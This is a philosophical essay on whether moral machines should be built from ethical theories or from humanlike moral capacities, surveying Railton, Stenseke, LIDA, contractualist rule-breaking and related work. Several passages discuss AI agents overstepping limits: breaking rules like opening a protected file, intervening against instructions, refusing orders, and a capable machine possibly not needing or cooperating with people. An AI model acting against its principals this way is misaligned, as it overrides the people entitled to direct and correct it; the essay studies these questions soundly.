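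The step from people to machines depends on the claim that a theory guides only an agent with certain capacities. Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, has argued for something close to this. In *The Use and Abuse of Normative Ethics for Moral Machines* (2023), he describes the moral resources that make normative theories useful in human life. He argues that machines lack the resources needed to justify using normative theory at all, and will lack them for the foreseeable future. In his doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), he names higher-order rationality, human-level autonomy, normative flexibility and "theory-specific cognition" among the missing capacities.

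These labels are broad, but Kant's test illustrates what they might cover. Someone using the test has to describe her planned act fairly, since "serving the soup" and "hiding a pill in the soup" may describe the same act, but only the first sounds innocent. She has to imagine everyone doing the same. She also has to recognise when the test gives the wrong answer. If everyone went to the shops early to avoid the crowd, the shops would be crowded early, but a sensible person would not conclude that going early is wrong. Without any of these abilities, she could make little use of the test.

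Critics can argue that designers should study the capacities first because we understand them so poorly. In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen traces many of the limits of artificial moral agents to our poor understanding of "what goes into making us moral agents". He adds that there are many theories and no consensus. Stenseke concludes that machine ethicists should pay closer attention to how norms work in human practices.

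None of these writers is committed to the whole argument. Wilks considers Gray's position circular. Allen told Dancy that he saw no good reason to give up on more limited moral machines in the meantime. Stenseke has designed artificial agents modeled on virtue ethics.

### The patient's grief

Suppose the patient's husband died four days ago. The care robot brings her blood pressure tablet at six, and she shakes her head. The robot's description of the situation includes that she is a competent adult, that she has refused once, and how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. Using a principle much like EthEl's, it accepts her refusal, reminds her at eight and nine, and reports her to the nurse at ten. Each action follows correctly from the principle. But her husband used to visit at six, and a good nurse who knew this would have seen that she needed attention immediately and could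 take the tablet later.

Adding an entry for grief would not be enough to fix this. Something would have to detect grief in patients who may be silent, talkative or angry, and somebody would have to decide what it implies. Grief might cloud her judgment, making her refusal less autonomous and giving the robot a reason to try again. It might equally be a reason to leave her in peace, telephone her daughter or keep her company. An entry that reads "bereaved: yes" is compatible with all of these, and a principle for balancing autonomy, harm and benefit does not select among them until someone has worked out how her grief affects all three.

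Railton argues that even if philosophers agreed on the fundamental principles of ethics, people would need a great deal of ethical understanding to apply them. They would have to recognise what counts as a harm in a particular case, compare the sizes of harms and benefits, and tell when circumstances have released someone from a promise. He thinks such understanding comes only with long experience and "is not contained within the principles themselves".

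A utilitarian might reply that the fault lies entirely in the description. Her theory already counts grief, because grief affects welfare, and she can tell the designers to look for anything else that does. This is a reasonable use of a theory, and it shows that theories can help people notice things. But only someone who can already recognise what affects welfare can follow that instruction.

Being moved by grief, in the sense that the argument needs, means that detecting grief can change what a robot does, and in an appropriate direction. A robot that classified the patient's tears as an obstacle to delivering the tablet would have detected the right feature but given it the wrong role. Allen thinks that a robot whose actions make someone sad or angry needs to re-evaluate those actions, though it should not always change them. The robot does not have to feel anything. Railton allows that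 an artificial system could give weight to other people's goals without reliving their experiences. *Artificial Persons* (2026) goes further, arguing that if an AI without sentience reliably grasps, applies and acts from normative considerations in a very wide range of circumstances, sceptics have to explain why its lack of sentience should make that capacity matter less.

### New cases and new features

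The claim that theory-first design derives judgments from a theory fits Jeremy exactly but MedEthEx less well. MedEthEx learned its principle from ethicists' verdicts, so judgment came before principle, as the critics think it should. The critics' best reply is to distinguish how the designers got the principle from how the machine uses it. The ethicists could draw on what they knew of actual patients, whereas the program has only its principle and the scores. The critics should therefore claim only that a theory-first machine's verdicts depend on a principle, wherever it came from, since the later steps of the argument need no more than that.

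MedEthEx also counts against the claim that a theory works only in foreseen cases. The Andersons report that its principle worked for combinations of scores on which they had not trained it. They had still foreseen every kind of feature that a case could have, namely autonomy, harm and benefit. The critics should therefore say instead that a machine with a good principle can handle new combinations of the features its designers listed, but not a feature they left out.

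In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) argue that a machine has not implemented utilitarianism merely because it maximises some morally important quantity. It finds the best action from a table of numbers for the possible outcomes, much as a calculator finds a sum. But a person who is very bad at the calculations and always makes the wrong decision may still be a utilitarian, if she is trying to apply utilitarian principles.

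Dyrkolbotn and colleagues find autonomy missing, and they want to judge it from outside, so this supports the critics less than it seems to. They propose that a machine counts as an explicit ethical agent in a given choice if the theory that best predicts its behaviour identifies some of its options as ethical, and nobody can guarantee that it will always take one of them. Their example is a robot floor cleaner that generally avoids pushing toddlers down the stairs, although its manufacturer cannot promise that it always will. An observer could apply this test without knowing whether the program contains a moral theory or a trained network.

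The critics should accept some external test, since Railton's definition of sensitivity also concerns what an agent reliably does. Their claim about outputs then becomes a prediction that experiments can support or refute, namely that machines with a theory and little else will fail when they encounter an unlisted feature. If the critics instead insist that a machine could pass every such test and still lack real responsiveness, the dispute shifts to the nature of minds, and their advice to designers loses much of its point.

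*Artificial Persons* argues that the most advanced language models can already reason coherently about how to apply general commitments to particular situations, and can govern their behaviour by long constitutional documents. If they do this well, their success fits the claim that a theory can guide an agent only if the agent already has certain capacities, even though it might seem to be a counterexample. Developers train these models on an enormous quantity of human writing, which presumably supplies much of the competence needed to apply a principle.

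### What the history of our judgments settles

Gray's claim that people do not calculate before acting may be true of conscious thought, but Wilks objects that people do not act at random, so something must cause what they do. We do not know how we speak or see either, and AI researchers have spent decades suggesting mechanisms for both. Moral principles might also operate without our awareness, and how far they do is a question for psychologists. The critics can accept this possibility, because they need only the weaker claim that the explicit theories designers have programmed, such as Bentham's sum, do not ordinarily produce the nurse's judgments.

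Where a judgment came from does not settle whether it is correct. People were adding long before anyone wrote down axioms for arithmetic, but it would be odd to defend a mistaken sum on the grounds that adding came first. Similarly, moral theories might have arrived late in human history and still be the best guide to which of our judgments are true.

Railton's discussion of runaway trolleys shows how little we can conclude just from explaining a moral judgment. In one case, a trolley will kill five workers unless you pull a lever that diverts it towards a single worker. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. About 80% of Railton's students at the University of Michigan say you should pull the lever, and about 75% say you should not push the man. Some psychologists attribute the difference to a rapid emotional reaction to using muscular force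 on someone. Others have concluded from this explanation that we should discount the footbridge verdict.

Railton doubts the explanation. He describes a third case, in which you lure the man onto the track by beckoning to him from a distance. Between 60% and 70% of the students say that one should not do this, although it takes no force. Most also say that they would trust a roommate less for having pushed or beckoned, while the majority say that pulling the lever would not affect their trust. Railton suggests that the students are partly judging what kind of person would do such a thing. His evidence comes from informal classroom polls, which he describes as only suggestive.

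A utilitarian can accept Railton's explanation of what caused the students' verdict and still hold that one ought to push the man, because five deaths are worse than one. Other people may think that Railton's explanation makes the verdict look respectable, whereas the muscular-force explanation made it look like a quirk. If so, they are assuming that trustworthiness matters morally and that muscular force does not. An explanation of a judgment can help to justify or discredit it, but only together with a moral assumption like this one.

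The critics therefore cannot argue that theories lack authority because they came late, but they do not need to. They use the claim about human judgment only to draw attention to what people can already do when they pick up a theory. Those abilities remain a useful clue for designers even if many of our untutored judgments are wrong.

### Theories that correct judgments

Theories can also change what people think, not just systematise it. John Rawls used the term *reflective equilibrium* for the state in which a person's principles and her judgments about particular cases fit together, after she has revised some of each to remove the conflicts. Neither has automatic priority. Suppose a nurse readily accepts refusals from retired professors but argues with retired cleaners. She might drop the habit once she considers the principle that all competent patients have the same right to refuse.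 An evening with the bereaved patient might also convince her that the principle needs a qualification.

Railton's classroom provides a possible example. He asked students about two rules for a self-driving car that is about to hit five people on a crossing. Under one rule the car would swerve and kill a bystander, and under the other it would swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. At first a strong majority accepted sacrificing the bystander and rejected sacrificing the passenger. Over several years, approval of sacrificing the passenger rose from 35% to 65%, and the gap between the two rules closed over a term of class discussion. Railton tentatively suggests that students came to think about cars in terms of general rules, and so saw no reason to favour the passenger. If he is right, general thinking changed their judgments about cars but had little effect on the difference they saw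 between pulling the lever and pushing the man, which tended to survive a whole term of discussion.

Critics can reasonably reply that reaching reflective equilibrium requires the ability to judge cases as well as state principles. If MedEthEx recommended something cruel, the Andersons could recognise the cruelty and revise its principle. The program has no separate sense of cruelty to check its verdict against, so its designers have to do all the revising.

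A defender of the theory-first approach may be content with this arrangement, at least where a doctor sees every verdict before anyone acts on it. The reply is a stronger objection to machines that work alone. It is equally strong against a machine that has only trained reactions and cannot compare them with a principle, which is roughly what worried Guarini about his neural network. In the hybrid that Allen finds in people, pride, regret, shame or a reasoned resolve to live up to a principle can strengthen or weaken quick reactions.

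### A standard that nobody applies at the bedside

Many utilitarians would say that the critics have misunderstood what their theory is for. They would distinguish a *criterion of rightness*, which states what makes an act right, from a *decision procedure*, which is the method an agent follows in deciding what to do. Eugene Bales drew this distinction in 1971 to defend act utilitarianism against the complaint that nobody can calculate the consequences in time. In 1984, long before he wrote about machines, Railton used it to argue that a sincere consequentialist need not constantly calculate consequences. Someone who visits a friend in hospital out of affection may well do more good than someone who first works out whether the visit is optimal.

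Stenseke, following Derek Parfit, likewise separates theories as ideals from theories as decision procedures. His example is a driver who stops at a red light. She stops because there is a rule, and people's following it does a great deal of good, not because this particular stop will produce the most good.

The distinction matters for robots because calculation takes time. Suppose a robot can choose among four actions every hour. Over 12 hours it has 4¹², or about 17 million, sequences of actions to consider, and over 24 hours it has about 280 trillion, without counting the ways the patients might respond. Computer scientists call a problem of size *n* tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, and intractable if the number of steps has to grow like 2ⁿ. Stenseke argues that moral decisions involving planning, causal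 inference or learning are intractable unless designers constrain them.

A utilitarian therefore has a utilitarian reason not to build Jeremy. She should favour whichever robot would do the most good, and that might be one with a trained sensitivity to patients' moods and no utilitarian principle in its program. She can endorse the cognition-first approach without giving up her theory. If the critics' argument works, it counts only against using a theory as a machine's decision procedure.

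The critics can accept this and reply that it concedes a lot. If the theory is only a criterion, designers have to look elsewhere for what to put inside the machine, and the capacities of good nurses are an obvious place. Allen similarly suggested in his answer to Dancy that the main role of ethical theories may be to pick out dimensions on which people can evaluate actions afterwards, such as overall welfare, virtue and respect for others, even if nobody acts on those principles at the time. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *Epilogue—(Ro)bot Minds and Human Ethics*, say that the limitations of current theory as a basis for a machine's control system raise deep questions about what such theories are for.

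*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) offers a more radical answer by treating ethical theories as strategies for agents with limited resources. Such an agent must trade *moral breadth*, the range of beings it takes into account, against *moral depth*, the amount of inference it devotes to how they affect one another. On this view, theories such as deontology and consequentialism are locally efficient ways of meeting different demands, and no longer compete as accounts of moral truth. This is an attractive way to reconcile them, but a strategy is efficient only relative to some measure of success. If one robot thinks carefully about a single patient while another thinks briefly about the whole ward, we cannot say which has used its resources better until we know what counts as doing well. A standard for doing well would look very much like a criterion of rightness.

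### Which capacities count as moral?

The critics face the same difficulty when they put the capacities first. People have many capacities, and designers cannot tell which to build without some view about what is morally good.

Railton's account of child development illustrates the problem. Infants learn to recognise other people's goals and needs. As their social understanding grows, they also become more drawn to what is familiar and, somewhat later, to people they see as members of their own group. Concern for others and favouritism can both emerge as children learn about other people, so a designer who copies only the concern has made an ethical choice. Railton's definition already includes such a choice, because it requires an agent to respond *appropriately* to *ethically relevant* features. Although he is very sympathetic to the critics, he also turns to ethical theories when he lists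 social skills that involve this kind of responsiveness. He adds that virtually any widely held ethical theory would recognise them.

One way out would be to define moral competence without relying on any moral standard. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, come close to doing this. They place AI agents in simulated dilemmas, for instance whether to stop a chemical leak when the agent's instructions forbid it to intervene without approval, and they treat neither choice as the correct one. Instead they measure four things:

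- whether the agent makes the same choice when only the wording of the case changes;
- whether its tendency to intervene moves consistently in one direction, if it moves at all, as the potential harm increases;
- whether its choices are predictable and not like the toss of a coin;
- whether it avoids an option when everyone affected prefers a permitted alternative.

Libert and colleagues describe the last requirement as their framework's only normative commitment, but there seem to be others, though few people would object to them. Whoever built the test had to decide that danger to a nearby school matters morally and wording doesn't. An agent could also do wrong consistently and still get a perfect score, for example by refusing to intervene unless everybody agreed, however many children the leak threatened. This need not be a problem for Libert and colleagues, who offer the four conditions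 as a minimum that any aligned system must meet, whatever its moral target. But designers who want to know which capacities to build need more guidance than these conditions provide.

*Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating the moral reasoning of AI systems, proposes the opposite. Existing evaluations rely on descriptive ethics, the study of what people in fact value. According to the paper, these evaluations show what models appear to value, but not whether models can apply normative principles to specific cases. It calls for shared representations of normative theories, and for datasets in which experts help specify how norms apply in different contexts. On this view, researchers would need normative theory even to examine a system whose designer had started with moral cognition.

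The critics' best reply is that a moral standard need not be a moral theory. People can recognise cruelty to a patient without having a theory of cruelty. Stenseke recommends that designers begin with a particular practice, such as medicine, which already has ethical codes and settled expectations of its practitioners. Designers can use these to work out which capacities a machine would need. If existing methods cannot provide those capacities, he thinks the designers should work on something else.

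This reply answers part of the objection, but practices can be bad. The staff of a care home might habitually tie confused residents to their chairs, and a robot that fitted in with the home's practices would help tie them. Anyone who criticises the habit needs a standard that comes from outside the home, though it might be a simple conviction about dignity rather than a theory. Designers can escape the circle by starting with standards that most people accept, using them to pick out capacities, and revising the standards as they learn more. But they cannot strictly follow the critics' order, in which the capacities come first and ethics only afterwards.

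### What has to come first

A narrower argument survives these objections. A machine that applies a principle to a description of a case relies on something else to identify the features that matter and represent them properly. A principle may be all the machine needs when designers can list those features in advance and a doctor can supply the details, as with MedEthEx. But a robot alone on a ward at night has nobody to supply the details, and no improvement in its theory will make up for an inability to detect grief. Its designers have to give it that ability or keep someone nearby who has it. They also need moral standards from the beginning to decide what the robot should respond to and whether it responds well.

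At most, this argument shows that the machine must have the capacity, not that designers must first understand it. Designers might train a robot to respond well to grieving patients without knowing how it does so, just as parents bring up considerate children without a science of moral development. Our ignorance of what makes people moral agents can even be a reason not to wait, since machines already make decisions that harm people and nobody knows when we will gain that understanding.

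The critics can answer that designers who lack this understanding do not know what their robot has learned. It may have learned to recognise grief, or only the lowered voices and drawn curtains that accompanied grief in its training. Its behaviour would be the same in either case until it met someone who grieved without these signs, such as a widow who spoke normally and kept her curtains open.

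## What a cognition-first approach would build

To build a robot that recognises the widow's grief, and not just drawn curtains, designers would need some idea of how people recognise it. Railton's detailed proposal is that people learn to respond to moral considerations much as they learn their first language, and that a machine might learn to do so too. Other researchers have designed architectures and training methods with a similar aim, but few of these designs have become working machines.

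### What children learn about other people

Children learn to speak with surprisingly little explicit teaching, which led some theorists to conclude that they must be born with a grammar. Railton thinks children can learn much more of a language by prediction than those theorists supposed. An infant hears a great deal of speech, forms expectations about which sounds will come next, and adjusts them when they turn out wrong. Language has structure, so she predicts better once she represents that structure.

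A child also has to predict the people around her, since she depends on them for nearly everything. By nine months, infants can tell from someone's behaviour what that person is trying to do, and by sixteen months they can relate the person's means to their goals. Later they understand that other people may want different things, hold false beliefs or hide their emotions.

Railton compares this knowledge with an animal's knowledge of its territory. A foraging animal tracks where food lies relative to its own body, but it also has a map of the area that stays the same wherever the animal is. Similarly, infants learn both how adults treat them and how helpful and competent those adults are with other people. They use this impersonal information to decide whom to imitate. Such information is also useful for ethics, because judging an action fairly involves working out what the agent intended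 and how much the action matters to each person it affects, regardless of who is judging. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), he describes such representations as having a "quasi-moral structure".

This kind of learning requires trusting first and becoming more selective later. An infant who refused to rely on her eyes until she had proof that they were reliable would never get the proof, because she would have to use her eyes to find it. Railton thinks the same is true of her relations with people. Children start out curious, trusting and cooperative, and they learn from experience where to withdraw their trust. Toddlers will try to help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without encouragement or reward, and will share what they gain from a joint task with their partner.

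Three- and four-year-olds also resist some rules that adults give them. If a substitute teacher tells a class to raise their hands before speaking, the children do it, but if she tells them to jab the child next to them with a pencil first, they refuse and explain that it would hurt the other child. Most four-year-olds have heard many times that they must not hurt people, but Railton argues that they aren't just repeating that lesson, because children acquire these capacities even in societies that give them very little explicit moral teaching.

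### From prediction to choice

Railton's account of how this knowledge guides action draws on control theory, the study of how to regulate systems. According to the Good Regulator Theorem, an ideally effective and efficient regulator must use a model of the system it regulates. The regulator can run the model forwards to predict what each action would lead to, and backwards to learn from what happened. A nurse deciding whether to knock on the patient's door a third time can imagine the patient's reaction, and perhaps her own embarrassment at having intruded. She might also ask herself what sort of person would knock again. On this view, she evaluates the imagined scene and the people in it without deriving a verdict from a principle, although her model may include general knowledge about people. Whether adults' judgments work this way is an empirical question.

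He offers some ideas for building a machine that learns like this, though he says he has no expertise in how to do it. A machine could watch many hours of human behaviour and try to predict the next second, then the next minute. A second program could try to tell the machine's predictions from a person's, and the machine would improve until the program no longer could. Machines could also work as apprentices. A self-driving car might learn from a crowded holiday car park when to push forward and when to give way.

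In the interview, Railton describes a system that looks after an elderly person and detects a worrying vital sign that the person does not want reported. Railton hopes the system could consider whether keeping the secret is in the person's best interest, instead of simply adopting their preference. EthEl relies on an overseer to enter the likely harm, whereas Railton's system would have to work out for itself what was at stake. He accepts that it might get this wrong.

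One attraction of Railton's proposal is that the ethics might be hard to remove. Winfield made an ethical robot aggressive by changing less than one line of code. If a machine instead used the same knowledge of people to hold a conversation, plan a task and avoid hurting anyone, nobody could easily remove its moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. Railton thinks this matters because people with bad intentions will also have intelligent machines, and a machine that never questions its orders would carry out theirs. But a machine able to refuse orders might refuse good ones too. When an interviewer asked how to balance these risks, Railton began by saying he wished he had an answer.

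The weakest step in the argument is the one from understanding people to giving weight to their interests. Railton acknowledges that manipulative people can do well by exploiting a community, but he says they could not build and sustain one that is good at gaining knowledge. Self-driving cars that pooled their data, for example, would learn to drive safely much faster than cars that used it to gain an advantage over one another.

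This shows why a group does better if its members cooperate, but an individual may still do better by cheating. Cooperation mainly benefits parties who need each other, and a sufficiently capable machine might not need people. Railton suggests that even superintelligent machines should see that humans are more valuable as partners than as servants, but he admits this is speculation. It seems safer to assume that designers would have to give the machine its initial cooperativeness and some concern for other people's goals. That would be a moral choice, though a much smaller one than choosing a complete normative theory.

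### An architecture, a training ground and a set of norms

In 2010 Wendell Wallach, the computer scientist Stan Franklin and Colin Allen published a model of moral decision-making based on LIDA, a general architecture for artificial minds. LIDA grew out of a program that found new postings for US Navy sailors. It follows the psychologist Bernard Baars's *global workspace theory*, in which many specialised mental processes run at once and compete for attention, and the winning process broadcasts its information to all the others.

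A LIDA agent repeats a cycle several times a second. It interprets what it senses with the help of memory, selects the most important or urgent part for attention, broadcasts it to the whole system and chooses an action. Feelings, or states that serve the same function, help determine what counts as important. When a choice is difficult, the agent deliberates over many cycles. One process proposes an option, others support or object to it, and the agent acts on an option that goes long enough without an objection.

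Suppose the care robot worked like this on the evening the bereaved patient refused her tablet. One process might propose reminding her at eight. Another, prompted by a memory that her husband used to visit at six, might object that she needs company now. The robot might then consider calling the nurse, and do so if no process objected. A moral rule could prompt an objection, but the robot would not have to derive its whole decision from rules.

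The design lets grief influence the decision, but it does not explain how the robot would connect the husband's visits to the patient's refusal, which is the part that most needs explaining. Wallach, Franklin and Allen described how a LIDA agent could make moral decisions but did not build one that does, so their model of moral decision-making remains untested.

Julia Haas, a philosopher now at Google DeepMind, proposed in her 2020 paper *Moral Gridworlds* to train agents in gridworlds where they would learn to value moral goods as well as other things. A gridworld is a simple simulated environment, usually a board of squares, in which a program learns from rewards. Her main example uses a standard game from economics in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The agent would learn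 to trade off profit against fair dealing.

An agent that learned to make fair offers only because other players reject unfair ones would have learned to protect its profit. To teach it to value fairness, the designer has to make fairness rewarding in itself and decide how much profit the agent should give up for it. Haas presented her paper as a theoretical proposal and reported no trained agents, so the paper leaves open whether an agent that learned fairness on a grid would recognise unfairness anywhere else.

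Bertram Malle, a psychologist, and Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist, have come closer to a working robot. They want to give robots moral competence, which in their account requires a network of norms and a vocabulary for talking about them. The robot uses these to judge behaviour, choose its own actions and communicate, for instance by explaining or apologising for what it did. Norms depend on context. Talking loudly, for example, is fine in a canteen but wrong beside a sleeping patient. Malle and Scheutz think nobody could program every norm in advance, so a robot has to learn the ones that apply where it works.

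Scheutz's laboratory has built parts of this. In one demonstration, a small robot refused an order to walk forward off the edge of a table, then obeyed once the person promised to catch it. The robot could give its reason and change its decision when circumstances changed, which many of the machines in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey could not do. But the demonstration involved a single danger and showed only a small part of moral competence, and Malle and Scheutz described current robots' moral competence as rudimentary at best. Learning norms from people also creates a problem, because a robot that learns the norms of a care home will learn the bad ones too.

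### Computational ethics

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The *computational* level covers what problem the system solves and why. The *algorithmic* level covers how the system represents the problem and what steps it takes to solve it. The *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register, for example, solves the problem of adding prices. It might add decimal digits from right to left, carrying as needed, and it might do this with cogs or electronic circuits.

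Theory-first designers mostly start at the computational level, by specifying which verdicts are correct, and then use any algorithm that produces them. Their critics think designers also need to know something about the algorithms people use, because nobody can yet specify the correct verdicts well enough.

In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues proposed an approach that draws on both ethical theory and the study of moral cognition. They admire Marr's work on vision because it helped people build machines that see, and building those machines produced new hypotheses about human vision. They hope for the same exchange in ethics. Researchers would state moral principles and theories of human moral judgment as algorithms, precise enough to turn a description of a case into a verdict. Michael and Susan Anderson are among the co-authors, so at least some leading theory-first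 designers accept that machine ethics can benefit from the study of human judgment.

One example is *universalization*, a procedure that people seem to use when no rule fits a case. A person estimates how many others would like to do the same thing and could, works out what would happen if they all did, and judges the act by the result. Little harm follows if only one carer on a shift wants to leave ten minutes early, but if all six want to and did, the ward would be empty. The procedure resembles Kant's test, but here it is a hypothesis about how people make moral judgments, which psychologists can check.

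Awad and colleagues propose a computational version of reflective equilibrium. Researchers would express principles in logic or code and measure the judgments of representative samples of experts and the public.

An algorithm for allocating donated kidneys might begin by maximising the number of transplants, but several allocations may achieve the same maximum while giving kidneys to different people. If the designers break ties by favouring patients in better general health, they may find in testing that the algorithm disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses. They would then revise the principle and test it again.

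This is a research plan rather than a machine design, and it leaves open whose moral views a machine should follow. A German commission on autonomous vehicles ruled that a car must not use people's ages to decide whom to save, but surveys found that the public was typically willing to spare the young over the old. Awad and colleagues suggest that researchers could inform the public better, or estimate what people would think without ignorance and bias, but they do not settle whose view should prevail if the disagreement persists.

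The comparison with vision is also less helpful here. If a theory of vision implies that a square table is round, someone can measure the table, but no similar measurement can show whether a kidney allocation is right. The procedure can expose inconsistencies between principles and judgments, but two groups could remove their inconsistencies and still reach different answers.

### Rules as saved agreements

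Sydney Levine, joint first author of *Computational ethics*, has since developed one version of this programme further. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Levine, Franklin and colleagues start from *contractualism*, the view that people should settle what to do by the agreements they would reach under fair conditions. Nobody has time to negotiate every decision with everyone it affects, so they suggest that people use quicker approximations, and that AI systems should too.

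Bringing the people together to bargain takes the most effort. Simulating what they would agree to, called *virtual bargaining*, takes less. Reusing an earlier agreement as a precedent or a rule takes even less, so a rule, on this account, is a saved answer to a bargaining problem. Levine and colleagues also allow people to bargain about how much weight to give each person's welfare, so that an agent can later calculate with those weights.

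They suggest measuring how good an agreement is by multiplying together everyone's gains from it, compared with having no agreement. The product is zero if anyone gains nothing, so the measure favours arrangements from which everybody benefits. It makes sense only if nobody loses, because two losses would multiply to give a positive number. An agent should then choose the method *m* that maximises

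expected value of [ product of everyone's gains − cost of using *m* ].

Suppose a care robot must not enter a resident's room without permission. The resident is out at dinner, and water from her overflowing tap is coming under the door and will soon reach the room below. If the robot follows the rule, it waits for someone with authority to arrive. With invented numbers, waiting is worth 2 to the resident and 1 to her neighbour below, a product of 2. Going in to turn off the tap is worth 4 and 3, a product of 12. If simulating their agreement takes 1 unit of effort and following the rule takes none, the simulation is well worth the effort. But if the robot is only delivering clean towels, it would leave them outside under either method, so it should just follow the rule.

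An agent that can work out the reason for a rule could follow rules most of the time and still know when to break one. Levine and colleagues give the example of a sign that reads "emergency vehicles only". An ordinary car carrying doctors to an emergency might reasonably drive past it, whereas an ambulance driver on a social visit should not. An agent that follows only the wording will get both cases wrong, but one that can reconstruct the sign's purpose has a chance of getting them right.

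Researchers tested part of the idea by giving language models 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a research partner's protected file when nobody can reach the partner. In the 120 easy cases, the rule and the simulated bargain gave the same answer. In the 120 hard ones, everyone would benefit from breaking the rule. The researchers prompted the models to answer directly, to reason from rules, to simulate a bargain, or to choose between rules and bargaining depending on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

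All the methods did almost perfectly on the easy cases. Reasoning from rules used little text but did badly on the hard cases. Simulated bargaining did almost perfectly on the hard cases too, but used the most text. Letting the model choose its method gave results in between and used less text than bargaining. Letting it choose helped most with the smallest of the four models.

The experiment shows that prompts can make a model spend more effort where it is useful. It is weaker evidence about ethics, because Levine and colleagues set the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist ideal, and the bargaining prompt told the models to find the solution that was best for everyone. A model that followed this instruction well would score well whether or not contractualism is true. Levine and colleagues point out that future tests need a wider range of moral conflicts.

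Levine and colleagues propose a compromise between the two sides, in which contractualism supplies the criterion of rightness and methods inspired by human psychology supply the decision procedures. They say that utilitarians and others could substitute a different ideal. But somebody still has to choose the ideal and decide how much computing a given gain in agreement is worth.

### Breadth and depth

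Kanwal and colleagues, who regard whole theories as economical strategies, work at Marr's computational level and ask what makes a moral problem demanding for any limited agent. They represent a moral situation as a network, with a node for each morally relevant being and a link wherever one being's condition directly affects another's. An agent may simplify this network by grouping beings together, but it must then treat everyone in a group alike. Moral breadth, *b*, is the total number of nodes and links in the agent's simplified network. Moral depth, *H*, is how many time steps ahead the agent works out the consequences.

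In their simplest model, the agent has a computing budget *B* and can afford any combination for which

α*b* + β*bH*^*p* ≤ *B*,

where α and β are positive constants and *p* is at least 1. The first term is the cost of representing the network, and the second is the cost of tracing consequences through it. If *p* is 1 and the first term is small enough to ignore, an agent that doubles its breadth has to halve its depth.

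Their example concerns a moderator on a social network with two extremists, two moderates and one *connector*, who is the only link between the two groups. There are five people and six links, so representing everyone separately gives a breadth of 11. The moderator can sanction just the extremists or the connector as well. A sanction reduces someone's polarisation immediately but makes them resentful, and resentment raises polarisation later. Kanwal and colleagues score the outcomes so that numbers closer to zero are better:

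| Steps considered | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector, because this quickly stops polarisation from spreading. One that looks ten steps ahead foresees the connector's resentment reaching everybody, so it leaves the connector alone. Lack of breadth can cause the same mistake. If the moderator has grouped the connector with the extremists, it cannot sanction them separately, however far ahead it looks. In either case it ends up about 0.32 worse off than it could have been, although it has the right values and correctly understands how people influence one another.

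The familiar theories then appear as different ways to allocate the budget. Utilitarians consider many people at moderate depth, and contractualists consider a few people's objections in detail. Rule-followers save effort by excluding some actions from the start. A virtuous agent has already trained its dispositions, so it does no forecasting when it acts. Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures.

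They say they are not arguing for any particular theory, but their model is less neutral than this suggests. It defines the true moral value of an action as the total welfare that follows from it, with later welfare counting for less. Rules and virtues therefore succeed only to the extent that they approximate that total. A Kantian would not accept that the rule against deceiving patients is just a way to save computing time.

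The trade-off does not depend on this assumption, since any robot with limited resources faces it, whatever its moral theory. But the example has only five imaginary people, and the researchers chose its numbers to illustrate the point. They have not tested the model on human judgments or on a working machine.

### Does a moral machine need to feel anything?

None of these proposals requires a machine to have experiences. Some philosophers think they all therefore leave out something essential.

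Robert Sparrow argues in *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021) that machine ethicists misunderstand what ethics is. He thinks a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone in a similar situation. A daughter who wonders whether to move her mother into a care home cannot simply accept somebody else's answer, because she has to live with the decision as her own. Sparrow also thinks the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. He concludes that a machine, which has no such life, could offer only a shallow imitation of ethics.

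This is a good reason not to let a machine make the daughter's decision, but a weaker objection to the care robot, which needs no moral authority to detect that a patient is frightened and call a nurse.

Carissa Véliz objects that algorithms lack sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. She calls them "moral zombies" and argues that without sentience they are neither autonomous nor able to respond to moral reasons. On her view, a moral agent must "feel the pull" of those reasons.

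Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies to arguments of this kind. She imagines philosophers helping to build a robot that can have any capacity except *phenomenal consciousness*, the felt quality of experience. The robot could still have *access consciousness*, meaning that its memory, reasoning and other systems can all use the same information, much as in LIDA's broadcast. Semler argues that the robot could be a moral agent because it could act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them.

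Pain is a hard case for Semler, since someone who had never felt pain would seem to be missing the main thing about it. She agrees that the robot's concept of pain would be incomplete. But the robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes people's behaviour. She thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations and how to fulfil them.

In Semler's account, an agent that responds to moral reasons must be able to identify the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against an action, and change its decision when they change. An agent can have one of these abilities and lack another. For example, a person may know that pain is a reason to stop but be bad at reading faces. Semler argues that none of the three requires feelings, although feelings often help people judge quickly and accurately. Feelings can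 also mislead, as when fear or self-interest makes it harder to do the right thing.

Semler makes a strong case that feelings are not necessary in principle, but she allows that a robot without them may need to be more sensitive in other ways to compensate. This could be difficult to engineer. If people notice distress largely because it distresses them, someone has to design a substitute that works equally well, and Semler does not claim that this will be easy.

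Railton agrees that agents can live by norms without feelings, and points out that governments and companies make and keep commitments without a unified consciousness. The comparison gives him limited support because Semler's robot would contain no consciousness at all. As she notes, defenders of a consciousness requirement can answer that companies have conscious members.

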